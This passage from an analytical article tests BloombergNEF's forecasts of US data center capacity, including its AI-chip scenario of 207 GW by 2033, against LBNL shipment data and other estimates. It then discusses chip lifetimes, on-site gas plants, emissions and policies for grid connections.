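| LBNL's mix for 2030 | 2.0 GW | 0.91 GW | 8.0 TWh |

The same chips use more than twice as much electricity for training as for inference, but the company has to build 2 GW either way. Similarly, in LBNL's scenarios, assuming busier inference servers with higher idle power raises electricity use by about a fifth without changing the capacity needed.

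The energy figures in the table are probably too high because servers seldom reach their rated power, so the operational fraction should be below 1. In LBNL's reference case, the average draw of a server with four GPUs peaks at just over 2 kW, compared with 3.2 kW in the example's 2030 mix. Some of that difference comes from older and less powerful servers in LBNL's installed base. At 2 kW per server, the million GPUs would use about 5 TWh a year.

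LBNL estimates capacity from average draw instead of adding up rated power. It divides the average draw of all data centers by 50%, its estimate of how much of their grid connection capacity they use on average. That share is low partly because operators request spare capacity in case equipment fails or needs maintenance. For the million GPUs with the 2030 mix, this method gives 1.8 GW, close to the 2.0 GW from rated power. With LBNL's lower average draw, it would give about 1.1 GW.

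Smith and colleagues warn that converting between energy and capacity is difficult without better data on how the two relate, and the gap between 1.1 GW and 2.0 GW for the same million chips supports their warning. An upper bound more or less has to start from rated power, which gives the higher figure. Operators who know that their servers never all peak at once can fit more of them into a building than the ratings suggest, so they would need fewer gigawatts for the same chips.

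### Checking 207 GW against shipments

Readers can use the example to test whether BNEF's figure is reasonable. At 2 GW per million GPUs of this type, 207 GW would power about 104 million, and 325 GW about 163 million.

In the data LBNL uses, annual US shipments rise by about 2 million accelerators a year on average, from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. If they kept rising at that pace, they would reach 25 million in 2033. With a five-year service life, the installed base at the end of 2033 would be the sum of the last five years:

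17 + 19 + 21 + 23 + 25 = 105 million accelerators

That many would need about 210 GW, close to BNEF's 207 GW. If no accelerator shipped since 2024 had been retired, there would be 160 million in use, and they would need 320 GW in the US alone.

The inputs are too rough to justify such a close match with 207 GW. The figures for the last three years extend someone else's forecast in a straight line. The count includes custom chips, many of which need less power than a B300, and it assumes that all of them go to the US. Correcting for either would lower the result, while a rated power above 7 kW per server would raise it.

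Even so, the calculation shows that BNEF didn't need an extreme view of the chip market to reach 207 GW, because extending a shipment forecast from late 2025 at its average pace gives about the same figure. It also suggests that BNEF either subtracts retired chips or expects many fewer sales than IDC does.

A similar test in dollars is much rougher. If sales grew at a constant rate from TechInsights' $220 billion in 2025 to $800 billion in 2030, they would total about $2.8 trillion over those six years. The total through 2033 would be $5.2 trillion if sales then stayed level, or $6.9 trillion if they kept growing at the same rate. Dividing the two 2033 totals by 325 GW gives $16 billion to $21 billion of chips per gigawatt, or roughly $32,000 to $42,000 for each GPU in the example.

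These are the prices at which TechInsights' forecast would be consistent with BNEF's capacity if no chips retired, not estimates of actual chip prices. If the average accelerator sold for half as much, the same revenue would represent twice as many chips, which would need twice the capacity at the same power per chip. A chip-based forecast therefore depends as much on its price assumption as on its sales outlook, and BNEF has published neither.

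### Checking 325 GW against 1,935 TWh

Press reports of the July outlook cite an additional 1,935 TWh a year, nearly as much electricity as India uses. This figure seems to belong to the chip scenario because, like the 325 GW, it is for worldwide growth up to 2033, though neither IT之家 nor ITdaily connects the two.

Another BNEF forecast supports the connection. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), published in November, forecasts that world data center demand will almost quadruple to 2,354 TWh by 2035, which implies growth of roughly 1,750 TWh from today's level. An extra 1,935 TWh by 2033 is more growth in less time, so the figure is unlikely to come from an ordinary forecast of what developers will build, but it fits a scenario in which nothing limits construction.

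If the two figures belong together, the 325 GW would draw 221 GW on average, a utilization of 68%. BNEF used nearly the same rate, 69%, in December 2025 for all US data centers in 2035. It may have applied a rate from its main forecast to the chip scenario without modeling the workload of AI servers separately.

LBNL's assumptions imply a rate much lower than 68%. With an operational fraction of 1, a server draws an average of 84% of its rated power for training, 36% for inference and 46% for the 2030 mix. At 46%, the 325 GW would use about 1,300 TWh a year, a third less than the reported figure. The average would reach 68% only if training accounted for two thirds of AI server power, but LBNL expects training's share to be about a fifth by 2030.

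Part of the difference could come from what BNEF counts as capacity. If its 325 GW covers only computing equipment and the 1,935 TWh covers whole facilities, an AI facility's PUE of 1.14 lowers the utilization to 60%. LBNL's formula gives about the same result with the 40% computing utilization for inference assumed in LBNL's previous edition. BNEF may also calculate capacity from the peak power that operators expect servers to draw, which would be lower than the servers' rated power and would raise the calculated utilization.

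The disagreement over utilization affects energy use, in terawatt-hours, much more than capacity, in gigawatts. If utilization were lower, power plants would burn less fuel for these chips, and the companies that own the chips would pay less for electricity. But BNEF's 207 GW would stay the same as long as it bases capacity on rated power, because developers would still have to build for the hours when the chips run at full power.

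## Why do the two models disagree, and what could close the gap?

BNEF's chip-based forecast for the US exceeds its base model by 42 GW in 2030 and by 63 GW in 2033. Utility Dive reported the 2030 figure from the July briefing, where BNEF's analysts said it was more than four times New York City's peak load. The 2033 figure comes from BNEF's public article, where BNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints. On that view, chipmakers will sell more AI chips than US data centers can get power for.

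The two forecasts count different things, though, so the real gap could be a good deal larger or smaller than 63 GW.

### What the 63 GW compares

Subtracting 63 GW from 207 GW leaves 144 GW for the base model in 2033. BNEF hasn't published a base figure for that year, but interpolating between its figures of 118 GW for 2030 and 194 GW for 2035 gives a higher estimate, about 164 GW if demand grows linearly or 159 GW if it grows at a constant percentage rate.

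For the total to be only 144 GW in 2033, developers would have to add 26 GW in the three years after 2030 and then 50 GW in the next two, increasing the pace from about 9 GW a year to 25 GW. BNEF expects early-stage projects to open late in the forecast period, but such a sudden jump is unlikely.

Both figures may be capacity additions since 2023, though BloombergNEF hasn't confirmed this. It describes the chip figure as capacity added, and it defines the gap as the difference between what chip shipments imply "should get built" by 2033 and what "will actually get built". If the base model adds 144 GW and ends at 164 GW, the US would have started 2023 with about 20 GW.

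BNEF's historical figures show 34 GW at the end of 2024 and 28 GW a year earlier, suggesting a somewhat higher starting point of around 24 GW at the end of 2022. The base model's additions would then be 135 to 140 GW, which is closer to 144 GW than the estimated totals are. Other counts of early capacity are lower. Bloom Energy, which makes on-site power equipment, put operating US data centers at about 25 GW in 2024, according to Utility Dive.

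A one-year difference in dates could also explain the 144 GW figure. If the base model grows at a constant percentage rate, it reaches 144 GW at the end of 2032. The figure could therefore be a total if BNEF's comparison is for the start of 2033.

The 42 GW gap in 2030 doesn't settle the question. The chip scenario comes to 160 GW that year if the gap is added to the 118 GW total, or 136 GW if it is added to the additions since 2023, which are about 94 GW. The shipment forecast in LBNL's report, scaled to reach 207 GW in 2033, would give about 148 GW in 2030, halfway between the two.

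The size of the gap doesn't depend much on the answer. Comparing additions with additions gives a gap of 67 to 72 GW, not far from BNEF's 63 GW. Subtracting the estimated 2033 total from 207 GW would understate the gap, at 43 to 48 GW, because the total includes data centers that opened before 2023.

### The gap for AI servers alone

A larger problem is that the chip scenario covers only AI servers, while the base model covers all data centers. BloombergNEF says the real shortfall therefore exceeds 63 GW, but it doesn't say by how much.

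A rough estimate requires AI's share of the base model in 2033. BNEF's public figures suggest a share of about half in 2035. This table applies three possible shares to a 2033 total of 164 GW, ignoring the small amount of AI capacity that was running before 2023:

| AI share of base capacity in 2033 | AI capacity in the base model | Gap to 207 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82 GW | 125 GW |
| 60% | 98 GW | 109 GW |
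| 70% | 115 GW | 92 GW |

The higher shares allow for AI servers in colocation space, which BNEF lists as a separate category. LBNL's model also supports a share above half. Smith and colleagues project that AI servers will use 55% of US data center electricity in 2030, and adding the cooling and other overheads of AI facilities brings this to just over 60%. AI's share of capacity would be the same, because LBNL converts all electricity use to capacity at the same rate.

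The like-for-like gap is therefore probably 90 to 125 GW, or 1.5 to 2 times the published figure. The base model has room for only 40% to 56% of the AI servers in the chip scenario. Housing all of them alongside the ordinary servers would take roughly 255 to 290 GW in 2033. Cooling and other overheads would add nearly 30 GW to both the requirement and the gap if the 207 GW covers only computing equipment.

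### Whether BNEF subtracts retired chips

The size of the gap also depends on whether the 207 GW excludes retired chips, which BNEF hasn't said. If BNEF added up the power of every chip sold, and chips last five years, only about 143 to 159 GW of the 207 GW would still be running at the end of 2033. The published gap would then shrink to 15 GW or disappear. The gap for AI servers alone, at a 60% share, would fall from 109 GW to between 45 and 61 GW. If BNEF already subtracts retired chips, which is more likely, neither gap changes.

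### Whether energy explains the gap

BNEF's public description of the base model doesn't mention capping construction at the available power. Power affects the forecast through development times, because developers have to secure a supply before they build. It also affects the historic build rates, as does every other reason projects fail, such as lack of financing or local opposition. The gap between the forecasts reflects all of these causes.

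The gap may also reflect projects that nobody had announced by July 2026. The sales outlook would include their chips, but BNEF's database couldn't include the projects. At BNEF's average speeds, a hyperscaler could start a project as late as September 2028 and open it by the end of 2033, while other developers would have had to start by August 2025. Unannounced projects can't explain the 42 GW gap in 2030, because none would open in time at these speeds, but they could explain part of the increase to 63 GW.

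Still, there is good evidence that a lack of power is holding up construction. In its November study of grid policy, BloombergNEF says grid constraints are delaying new connections and projects in the US and Europe, and that developers have responded by planning their own gas plants. Morales (2026) also identifies power grids as the real bottleneck, ahead of AI chips, in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, an account of the International Energy Agency's latest outlook.

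SemiAnalysis disagrees, at least about the next few years. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in March that the main constraint had become the supply of chips and memory. All the main families of accelerators were moving to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's N3 manufacturing process. TSMC was short of cleanroom space for new equipment and wouldn't be able to meet demand fully for two years. Makers of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need couldn't keep up either.

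By October, SemiAnalysis was forecasting that developers would build more than 50 GW of data centers worldwide in 2027. It based the forecast partly on 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that were already at an advanced stage of construction. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) wrote that chips and memory could overtake data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027–28.

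BNEF's chip scenario adds 325 GW worldwide from 2023 to 2033, an average of about 30 GW a year. If developers build the 50 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027, they may have more new space than the chips in BNEF's upper-bound scenario could fill that year, which would reverse BNEF's gap. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, and the investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 GW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

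Both firms could be right, because SemiAnalysis describes a chip shortage up to 2028, while BNEF's first published gap is for 2030, by which time chipmakers will have had several years to expand. But if the shortage lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expects, BNEF's sales-based figure would be too high, and BNEF's two forecasts would move closer together even if the power supply did not improve.

### How much LBNL's tests change

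BNEF lists four developments that could close the gap. Developers could build data centers and power capacity at unprecedented rates, though that depends on how much power they can get. The other three would reduce the number of chips that need power in the US. Owners could replace their chips sooner, put more of them abroad or buy fewer.

LBNL's report gives an idea of how much these would matter. Smith and colleagues changed one or two assumptions at a time in their model and recalculated US electricity use in 2030. They say the capacity of grid connections would change in proportion to electricity use, except in the case with busier inference servers, and the capacity figures here follow that rule:

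| Case | Electricity use in 2030 | Change | Grid connection capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh | – | 148 GW |
| Accelerators last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | −9.1% | About 135 GW |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −10.8% | About 132 GW |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% | About 151 GW |
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 TWh | +20.6% | 148 GW |

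The percentages are for all US data centers, including ordinary servers and storage that these changes don't affect, so the effect on AI servers alone is larger. With a four-year life, the number of AI servers in use in 2030 falls from nearly 19 million to 16 million, or by about 16%.

That larger effect is the relevant one for BNEF's 207 GW, which covers only AI servers. The next table applies similar changes to it, assuming that BNEF subtracts chips after five years and that shipments keep growing by 2 million a year, as in the earlier check of the 207 GW against LBNL's data:

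| Change | US capacity for AI servers in 2033 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips last 4 years | 173 GW | 34 GW |
| 15% fewer chips in the US | 176 GW | 31 GW |
| Both | 147 GW | 60 GW |
| Chips last 3 years | 136 GW | 71 GW |

A one-year change in service life and a 15% change in the number of chips, both within the range LBNL considers plausible, would together close nearly all of the published gap but only about half to two thirds of the like-for-like gap.

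### Replacing chips sooner

Smith and colleagues keep shipments the same when they shorten the chips' service life, so fewer chips are in use. They do this because they think current purchases already reflect how long buyers expect chips to last. If owners instead bought an extra chip for every one they scrapped early, sales would rise and the number in use wouldn't change.

BNEF says owners might replace chips to make room for "newer, more efficient hardware". Newer chips do more computing per watt but tend to draw more power in total. Retiring old chips would narrow the gap because they would stop using power, but replacing each one with a chip that draws more power could widen it.

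An owner whose site can't get more power can do more computing by replacing old chips with new ones early. But when new chips are hard to get, an old chip is worth keeping as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

Evidence in early 2026 suggested that owners were keeping old chips. Chiam and colleagues reported that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Smith and colleagues' evidence for long service lives includes a report that Google's eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used. LBNL's highest case uses a life of 5.5 years. That lifespan would add about 15 GW to BNEF's figure for 2033.

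If BNEF is right about energy constraints, a large surplus of chips over available power would give owners a strong reason to scrap the less efficient ones, so part of the gap would tend to close by itself. The average chip life would have to fall to a little over three years to close the published gap this way, and to about two years to close the like-for-like gap.

### Putting more chips abroad

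BNEF expects the US to get 64% of the capacity that AI chips add worldwide. Each percentage point of that share equals about 3 GW, so the published gap would disappear if the US share were 44%.

That is close to the US share of all data centers in 2024. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) cites International Energy Agency estimates of 42 GW in the US and about 55 GW elsewhere, which put the US share at 43%. If companies distributed AI chips around the world the way existing data centers are distributed, BNEF's two forecasts would nearly agree.

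AI chips are probably more concentrated in the US than other servers are, since most of the largest buyers are American. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers outside the US fell from 69% in fiscal year 2023 to 53% in fiscal year 2025, according to the company filing that London Economics International cites. These figures are hard to compare with BNEF's 64%, because some foreign customers build servers that end up in American data centers.

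LBNL doesn't separately test the effect of chips being installed abroad. Its case with 15% fewer accelerators is meant to cover both foreign installations and further cuts to shipment forecasts. If 15% of the chips that BNEF assigns to the US were installed abroad instead, the US share would drop from 64% to 54%.

Moving chips abroad helps only where power is easier to get than in the US. In a November study, BNEF described similar grid delays in Europe but relatively fast connections in some emerging markets.

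### Buying fewer chips

The number of chips sold would have to be 30% lower than BNEF assumes to close the published gap on its own, and 44% to 60% lower to close the like-for-like gap.

Those are large cuts, but IDC's forecast of 2030 accelerator shipments fell by as much as half between fall 2023 and December 2025. Part of that drop comes from the switch to counting future chips in B300 units, so the drop overstates the change in actual production. But even the reported shipments for 2023 and 2024 came down. Partly for that reason, LBNL's estimate of 2024 electricity use, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the range in its previous report.

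However, IDC's revenue forecasts rose between mid-2025 and December 2025. This combination could mean either more or less capacity in a model like BNEF's, which starts from sales.

Take an example with invented prices. An old forecast has 2 million chips at $20,000 each, and each chip needs 1 kW, so $40 billion of sales requires 2 GW. A new forecast has 1 million chips at $50,000 each, so sales rise to $50 billion while the number of chips halves. The result depends on the power of the new chips:

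- If each needs 2 kW, the total stays at 2 GW.
- If each needs 1.5 kW, the total falls to 1.5 GW.
- If the forecaster doesn't update the model and keeps the old ratio of gigawatts to dollars, it gives 2.5 GW.

A forecaster who uses the old ratio raises the capacity forecast by 25% when the true change is zero or a 25% drop. BNEF may well update its ratio each time, but readers can't check whether it does.

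Recent revisions to sales forecasts have been mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence, which supplies BNEF's sales outlook, raised its estimate of the generative AI market in 2032 from $1.8 trillion to $2.3 trillion, according to Structured Retail Products, a financial trade publication. That market includes software and services as well as hardware, so the increase doesn't translate directly into chip sales. In November, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of accelerator spending in 2030.

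Uncertainty about custom chips matters much less. Omdia expects more shipments of them than IDC does, so LBNL tested a 15% increase, which raised estimated US electricity use by only 2.4%.

### Why busier chips don't change the gigawatts

The largest change in LBNL's tests, a 20.6% increase in electricity use, came from raising both the computing utilization of inference servers and their idle power from 20% to 30%.

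For a server rated at 7 kW that does only inference and draws its full rated power when busy, the averages are:

reference case: 7 kW × (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.5 kW

busier case: 7 kW × (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 3.6 kW

The server draws 40% more electricity over the year, but its peak draw is 7 kW in both cases, so the owner needs the same size grid connection. Across all US data centers, LBNL's capacity figure stays at 148 GW, and the average draw rises from 50% to about 60% of that capacity.

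Busier servers could still narrow BNEF's gap indirectly, by letting companies do the same work with fewer chips. At 30% computing utilization, each chip does 50% more work than at 20%. But companies buy enough servers for their busiest hours, so they could buy fewer only if they moved some of that work to quieter hours. Adding work at night would raise utilization without reducing the number of servers they need in the afternoon.

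### When chips suggested that forecasts were too high

A year before BNEF's outlook, the consultancy London Economics International used chip supply to argue that utilities and grid operators were planning for more data centers than the world's chipmakers could fill. BNEF's scenario has the opposite imbalance, with more chips than US data centers can house. The consultancy called its calculation a "sanity check" and said it wasn't trying to forecast chip production.

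It began by adding up forecasts from utilities and grid operators covering 77% of the US power sector, using the lowest forecast where there was a choice. The total was 57 GW of growth in data center demand from 2025 to 2030.

Then it estimated the power needed for each AI chip, including cooling and a share of the other equipment in a data center. The estimate is a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and rises to more than 1,750 watts in 2030, because newer chips use more power for the same area of silicon. At those rates, the US would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

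London Economics International based its estimate of world supply on the 3.85 million data center GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed shipments would grow 19% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, with growth slowing to 7.6% by the end of the decade, and reach 7.9 million chips in 2030. All the chips made from 2025 to 2030 would support 63 GW, so the US forecasts would require 90% of them. Since the US accounted for less than half of world demand, the consultancy concluded that developers couldn't build everything in the forecasts.

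The consultancy's figure for power per chip is close to the 2 kW in the earlier example of a million GPUs, but its estimate of the number of chips is weaker. LBNL's data show just over 7 million accelerators going to the US in 2024, of which about 5 million were GPUs. The consultancy's method gives only 4.6 million chips for the whole world that year. LBNL's 2030 figure for the US is 19 million, more than twice the consultancy's world total.

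One reason is that London Economics International left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Another is that it took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. AI chip production can grow much faster than the industry when manufacturers switch production lines from other chips to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of output from TSMC's N3 process to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, displacing chips for smartphones and PCs.

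Based on LBNL's shipment data and London Economics International's own figure for power per chip, the accelerators going to the US from 2025 to 2030 could use about 137 GW. The 57 GW of growth that the consultancy considered unrealistic would take only about 42% of them. LBNL overstates the US total by counting all custom chips as going there, but correcting for that wouldn't bring the share close to 90%.

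BNEF's public article doesn't discuss London Economics International's argument, but the two can't both be right about chip supply. Extending London Economics International's growth rates to 2033 gives about 125 GW of AI capacity worldwide since 2023, compared with BNEF's 325 GW. If the lower figure is right, all the AI chips in the world would use less than the 144 GW that BNEF's comparison implies for the US, and the shortage would be of chips rather than energy.

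London Economics International could still be right that utilities' forecasts are too high, because it also found that developers request power for the same project in several places. Grid Strategies, another consultancy, said in late 2025 that utilities' forecast of 90 GW of additional data center load by 2030 was probably too high and that market analysis pointed to about 65 GW, Utility Dive reported. Even 65 GW is more than the 57 GW that London Economics International thought chipmakers couldn't supply.

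## Can enough power be supplied for either forecast?

Developers can reach the base model's 194 GW only if they build many of their own gas plants or the grid connects new customers faster than it ever has. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year, while the base model adds nearly 15 GW a year. If connections don't speed up, BloombergNEF says developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035. The AI chip scenario needs much more power, and BloombergNEF doesn't think the credible gas projects announced so far could supply it.

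### Where the 48 GW comes from

BNEF hasn't published its calculation, but a simple sum comes within a gigawatt of its figure:

47 GW at the end of 2025 + 10 years × 10 GW = 147 GW

194 GW − 147 GW = 47 GW

Rounding could explain the difference, since a record of 9.9 GW would give 48 GW. The sum assumes the grid already supplies all of the existing 47 GW. This is nearly right, because in March 2026 BNEF counted only 2 GW of on-site gas operating at data centers worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

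It also assumes that the grid matches its best year for ten years in a row. Each gigawatt a year above or below that pace changes the need for on-site gas by 10 GW.

That matters because the press reported a lower record. Tom's Hardware put it at 7.1 GW and said that holding this pace through 2035 would leave a 19 GW shortfall even after on-site gas. Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* reported nearly the same figures. At 7.1 GW a year, the grid could serve 118 GW by 2035, leaving 76 GW of demand unmet. A 19 GW shortfall would then mean that BNEF expected on-site gas to supply about 57 GW.

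None of those figures is in BNEF's public article. The lower record may come from an older data series, in which US capacity grew by about 7 GW in 2025, from 34 GW to 41 GW. BNEF has since raised its figure for 2025 capacity to 47 GW. The calculations below use 10 GW, the record that BNEF has published.

On the same assumptions, meeting the base forecast requires 21 GW of on-site gas by the end of 2030, because the grid could serve 97 GW of the 118 GW of demand. The chip-based forecast is 42 GW higher that year, so meeting it requires about 63 GW of on-site gas.

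### The same sum for the chip scenario

Adding 10 GW a year for eight years would bring grid-connected capacity to 127 GW by the end of 2033. BNEF describes the chip scenario's 207 GW as capacity added since 2023, when the US already had roughly 24 GW, so the total would be 231 GW. Developers would need 104 GW of on-site gas to make up the difference, or 80 GW if the 207 GW were the total. The 231 GW excludes any ordinary servers added since 2023. Including them would raise the total to roughly 255 to 290 GW.

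BNEF's July article counts 124 GW of announced on-site gas, of which 56%, or about 69 GW, has a target date for starting operation. The last column of this table shows how fast the grid would have to connect data centers if developers built all 69 GW in time:

| Forecast | Capacity needed | On-site gas needed if the grid connects 10 GW a year | Grid connections needed with 69 GW of on-site gas |
|---|---|---|---|
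| Base model, 2035 | 194 GW | 47 GW | 8 GW a year |
| Chip scenario, 2033, as a total | 207 GW | 80 GW | 11 GW a year |
| Chip scenario, 2033, as additions | 231 GW | 104 GW | 14 GW a year |
| Chip scenario, 2033, with ordinary servers | 255–290 GW | 128–163 GW | 17–22 GW a year |

Even if the 207 GW is a total, the chip scenario needs more gas than the projects with dates could provide. BNEF says another 50 GW of speculative projects with no timeline gives the scenario "some extra head room". Building those too would bring on-site gas to about 119 GW, enough for the second and third rows but not the fourth. Reaching 119 GW would require nearly every announced plant to open by 2033, including those with no set date. BNEF therefore says the scenario depends on a significant increase in the grid's ability to connect data centers.

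These calculations overstate how much data center demand gas plants can meet, because they assume that each gigawatt of gas capacity supplies a gigawatt of data center. A site with no grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, so it has to build more than a gigawatt of capacity for each gigawatt it uses.

### How much gas developers are building

Announcements of on-site gas power have kept growing since July. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that by November, BNEF was tracking 165 GW of proposed on-site gas in the US and 181 GW worldwide. It also says that these totals are not a forecast of what developers will build.

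Much less has reached construction. Cleanview, a market intelligence firm that tracks these plants, counts 4.9 GW operating in the US and 15.8 GW under construction (Newsroom America, *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants*, 2026). The total, 20.7 GW, is almost exactly what is needed by 2030 under the base model if the grid keeps to its record pace. It is less than half of what is needed by 2035 under the base model and about a third of what is needed by 2030 under the chip scenario.

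To meet the base forecast, developers would need to finish the gas projects they have already started over the next four years, and then build about another 27 GW by 2035. The 165 GW of proposed projects is more than enough to cover that, but Latitude Media reported in July that most projects hadn't named an equipment supplier. Developers without a supplier may not have a place in the queue for turbines.

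### What delays the grid and the gas plants

Deloitte reported in 2025 that developers can finish a data center in a year or two, while most new power capacity takes longer. When a developer asks for a grid connection, planners study which upgrades the grid would need, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers. Approval can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America. The utility then has to buy and install the equipment. Tom's Hardware puts the wait for high-power transformers at up to five years, and Deloitte says new transmission lines can take more than ten years.

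The International Energy Agency warns in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that the growing pipeline of data centers is straining planning and regulatory systems and delaying grid connections and other approvals.

The grid also needs enough power plants to supply the data centers it connects. Bank of America estimates that the US may have to build over 230 GW of power plants within five years, while regulated utilities expect to add only about 93 GW, Utility Dive reported. The bank expects data centers to add about 125 GW of load in that time, well above the 71 GW increase in BNEF's base forecast between 2025 and 2030, so the shortage may be smaller under that forecast.

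Power companies are trying to catch up with demand, largely with gas. In August, PJM accepted proposals for 715 power projects totaling more than 200 GW, nearly half of it from gas plants, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In Louisiana, the utility serving a planned Meta data center has increased its planned gas plants from three to ten as the project has expanded.

These plants compete with on-site gas for the same turbines. Companies nationwide are developing 378 GW of gas-fired capacity, 50% more than before, according to Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, written for Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects. Haley and Walter's *U.S. Data Center Emissions Through 2040* puts the backlog for new turbine orders at three years. Deloitte reported in 2025 that gas plants without contracted equipment weren't expected to be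 available until the 2030s. A data center developer who orders a large turbine today may therefore wait nearly as long for it as for a grid connection.

Many developers avoid the longest queue by using smaller or simpler machines. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) cites Cleanview figures showing that about 46% of off-grid data centers plan to use simple-cycle turbines and about 34% plan to use reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. Combined-cycle plants get more electricity from the same gas by using a turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. Developers want these plants but struggle to get the turbines, according to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026).

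Wind, solar and batteries are faster to build than gas plants, BloombergNEF analyst Katrina White said in April (*Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power*, Bloomberg, 2026). But the government has cut financial incentives for them, and they face tariffs, slow permitting and their own waits for grid connections. A developer could avoid the wait for a grid connection by building them on site. In its November study of grid policy, BloombergNEF says few have done so, because renewables take up more land than gas and can't produce power on demand as reliably.

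### Why on-site gas is a bridge

Running a private power plant usually costs more than buying electricity from the grid. Developers pay more because a finished data center without power earns nothing, and the chips inside are worth far more than the plant. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) points out that every month of delay postpones the return on those chips. At $16 billion per gigawatt, the low end of the range calculated earlier from sales forecasts, chips that last five years would lose about $270 million of their value for each month of waiting.

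Vantage Data Centers generates its own power at a data center in Virginia because the local utility said it couldn't connect the site to the grid for many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines, which have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The company still plans to connect to the grid eventually.

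BNEF expects most data centers to end up with grid connections, Latitude Media reported. One reason is that private plants are hard to run well. An AI data center's power draw can swing sharply within a short time, and the IEA says these swings strain on-site gas plants, so developers increasingly need batteries too. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus told a Latitude Media podcast that there aren't enough workers with the electrical skills to build such systems.

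BNEF also pointed to performance problems reported at two of the most advanced gas-powered projects, Stargate Abilene in Texas and xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, after they were switched on. It warned that some capacity might take longer to reach full output. The base model could therefore correctly predict when data centers open but overstate how much power they can use at first.

The country could keep needing on-site gas even if each data center uses it only temporarily. When a site like Vantage's moves to the grid, it uses part of that year's 10 GW of connections, and another data center has to wait. Developers might move the turbines to the next site, but the total need for on-site gas in the base model would still grow by almost 5 GW a year. It would shrink only if the grid connected data centers faster than developers built them.

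### What the gas would emit

BNEF's November study, which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, estimates that all the announced on-site gas plants in the US would emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if developers built and ran them. BNEF says the added emissions would equal 10% of US power sector emissions in 2025. In August, Day and Chediak had calculated a 20% increase, also from BNEF's data on planned plants.

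The two percentages measure different things. Day and Chediak counted all the emissions from 126 GW of plants running at 60% of capacity, which would be 318 million tons, compared with about 1,485 million tons from the whole US power industry. By that measure, BNEF's 345 million tons would be 23% of the industry's emissions. But according to Newsroom America, only 152 million tons of it is in addition to what the same data centers would cause by using grid power. That addition is 10% of the industry's emissions.

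BNEF's numbers imply that on-site gas emits nearly 80% more than grid power per unit of electricity, near the top of Hausfather's range of 60% to 80%. The grid is cleaner because nuclear and renewables supply about 40% of its electricity, and because few on-site plants will use efficient combined-cycle turbines.

Methane leaks could make the difference larger. Hausfather cites an estimate by Olya Irzak of the company Frost Methane that 50 GW of on-site gas could cause 380 million tons of emissions over 18 months, including leaks. Per gigawatt, that is more than twice BNEF's figure.

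All these totals assume that developers build every plant, which neither BNEF nor Day and Chediak expect. If developers built only the 48 GW needed under the base model, the plants would emit about 100 million tons a year at BNEF's rate per gigawatt. About 44 million tons of that, equal to 3% of the power sector's 2025 emissions, would be additional to grid power.

BNEF is more worried that developers will keep running the plants after the grid connection arrives, since that may be cheaper once they have paid for them. It calls this a significant risk of locking in fossil fuel use.

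### Which policies speed up connections

The November study reviews connection policies in 17 markets and concludes that most are too new to judge:

| Policy | How it works | BNEF's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Financial commitments | Applicants pay fees or deposits, or agree to minimum bills | Stronger evidence of success than maturity requirements |
| Maturity requirements | Applicants must meet basic criteria to join the queue | Minimal evidence of faster connections |
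| Cluster studies | Planners study many requests together | No evidence yet of a positive impact from the Texas process |
| Bring your own generation | Data centers add new power plants to the grid to offset their demand | Can speed up access, but may mean more gas |
| Flexible connections | Data centers accept a supply that isn't guaranteed at all times | Can speed up connections |

Some of the evidence for requiring financial commitments comes from Ohio, where a new tariff more than halved one utility's pipeline of requests for power. The drop shows that the policy removes weak applications, but not that the remaining data centers get power sooner. With fewer requests, though, planners should be able to finish their studies sooner.

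Other countries choose among applicants when grid capacity is scarce. Singapore favors projects that serve national strategic goals, Spain ranks them by sustainability, and German grid operators give more weight to how ready a project is. These rules determine who gets connected first but don't necessarily increase the number of connections.

Data centers could increase the power supply by bringing new generation, which addresses the shortage of power plants as well as the queue for grid connections. Many US regions set no sustainability requirements, so a data center there can pay for a new gas plant on the grid. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas, but developers there must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Developers who choose gas in either country still need to find available turbines.

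The grid would have to connect almost 15 GW a year, about 50% more than its annual record, to meet demand in the base forecast without any on-site gas. The study's public summary contains no evidence of a policy producing an increase that large.

### Local opposition

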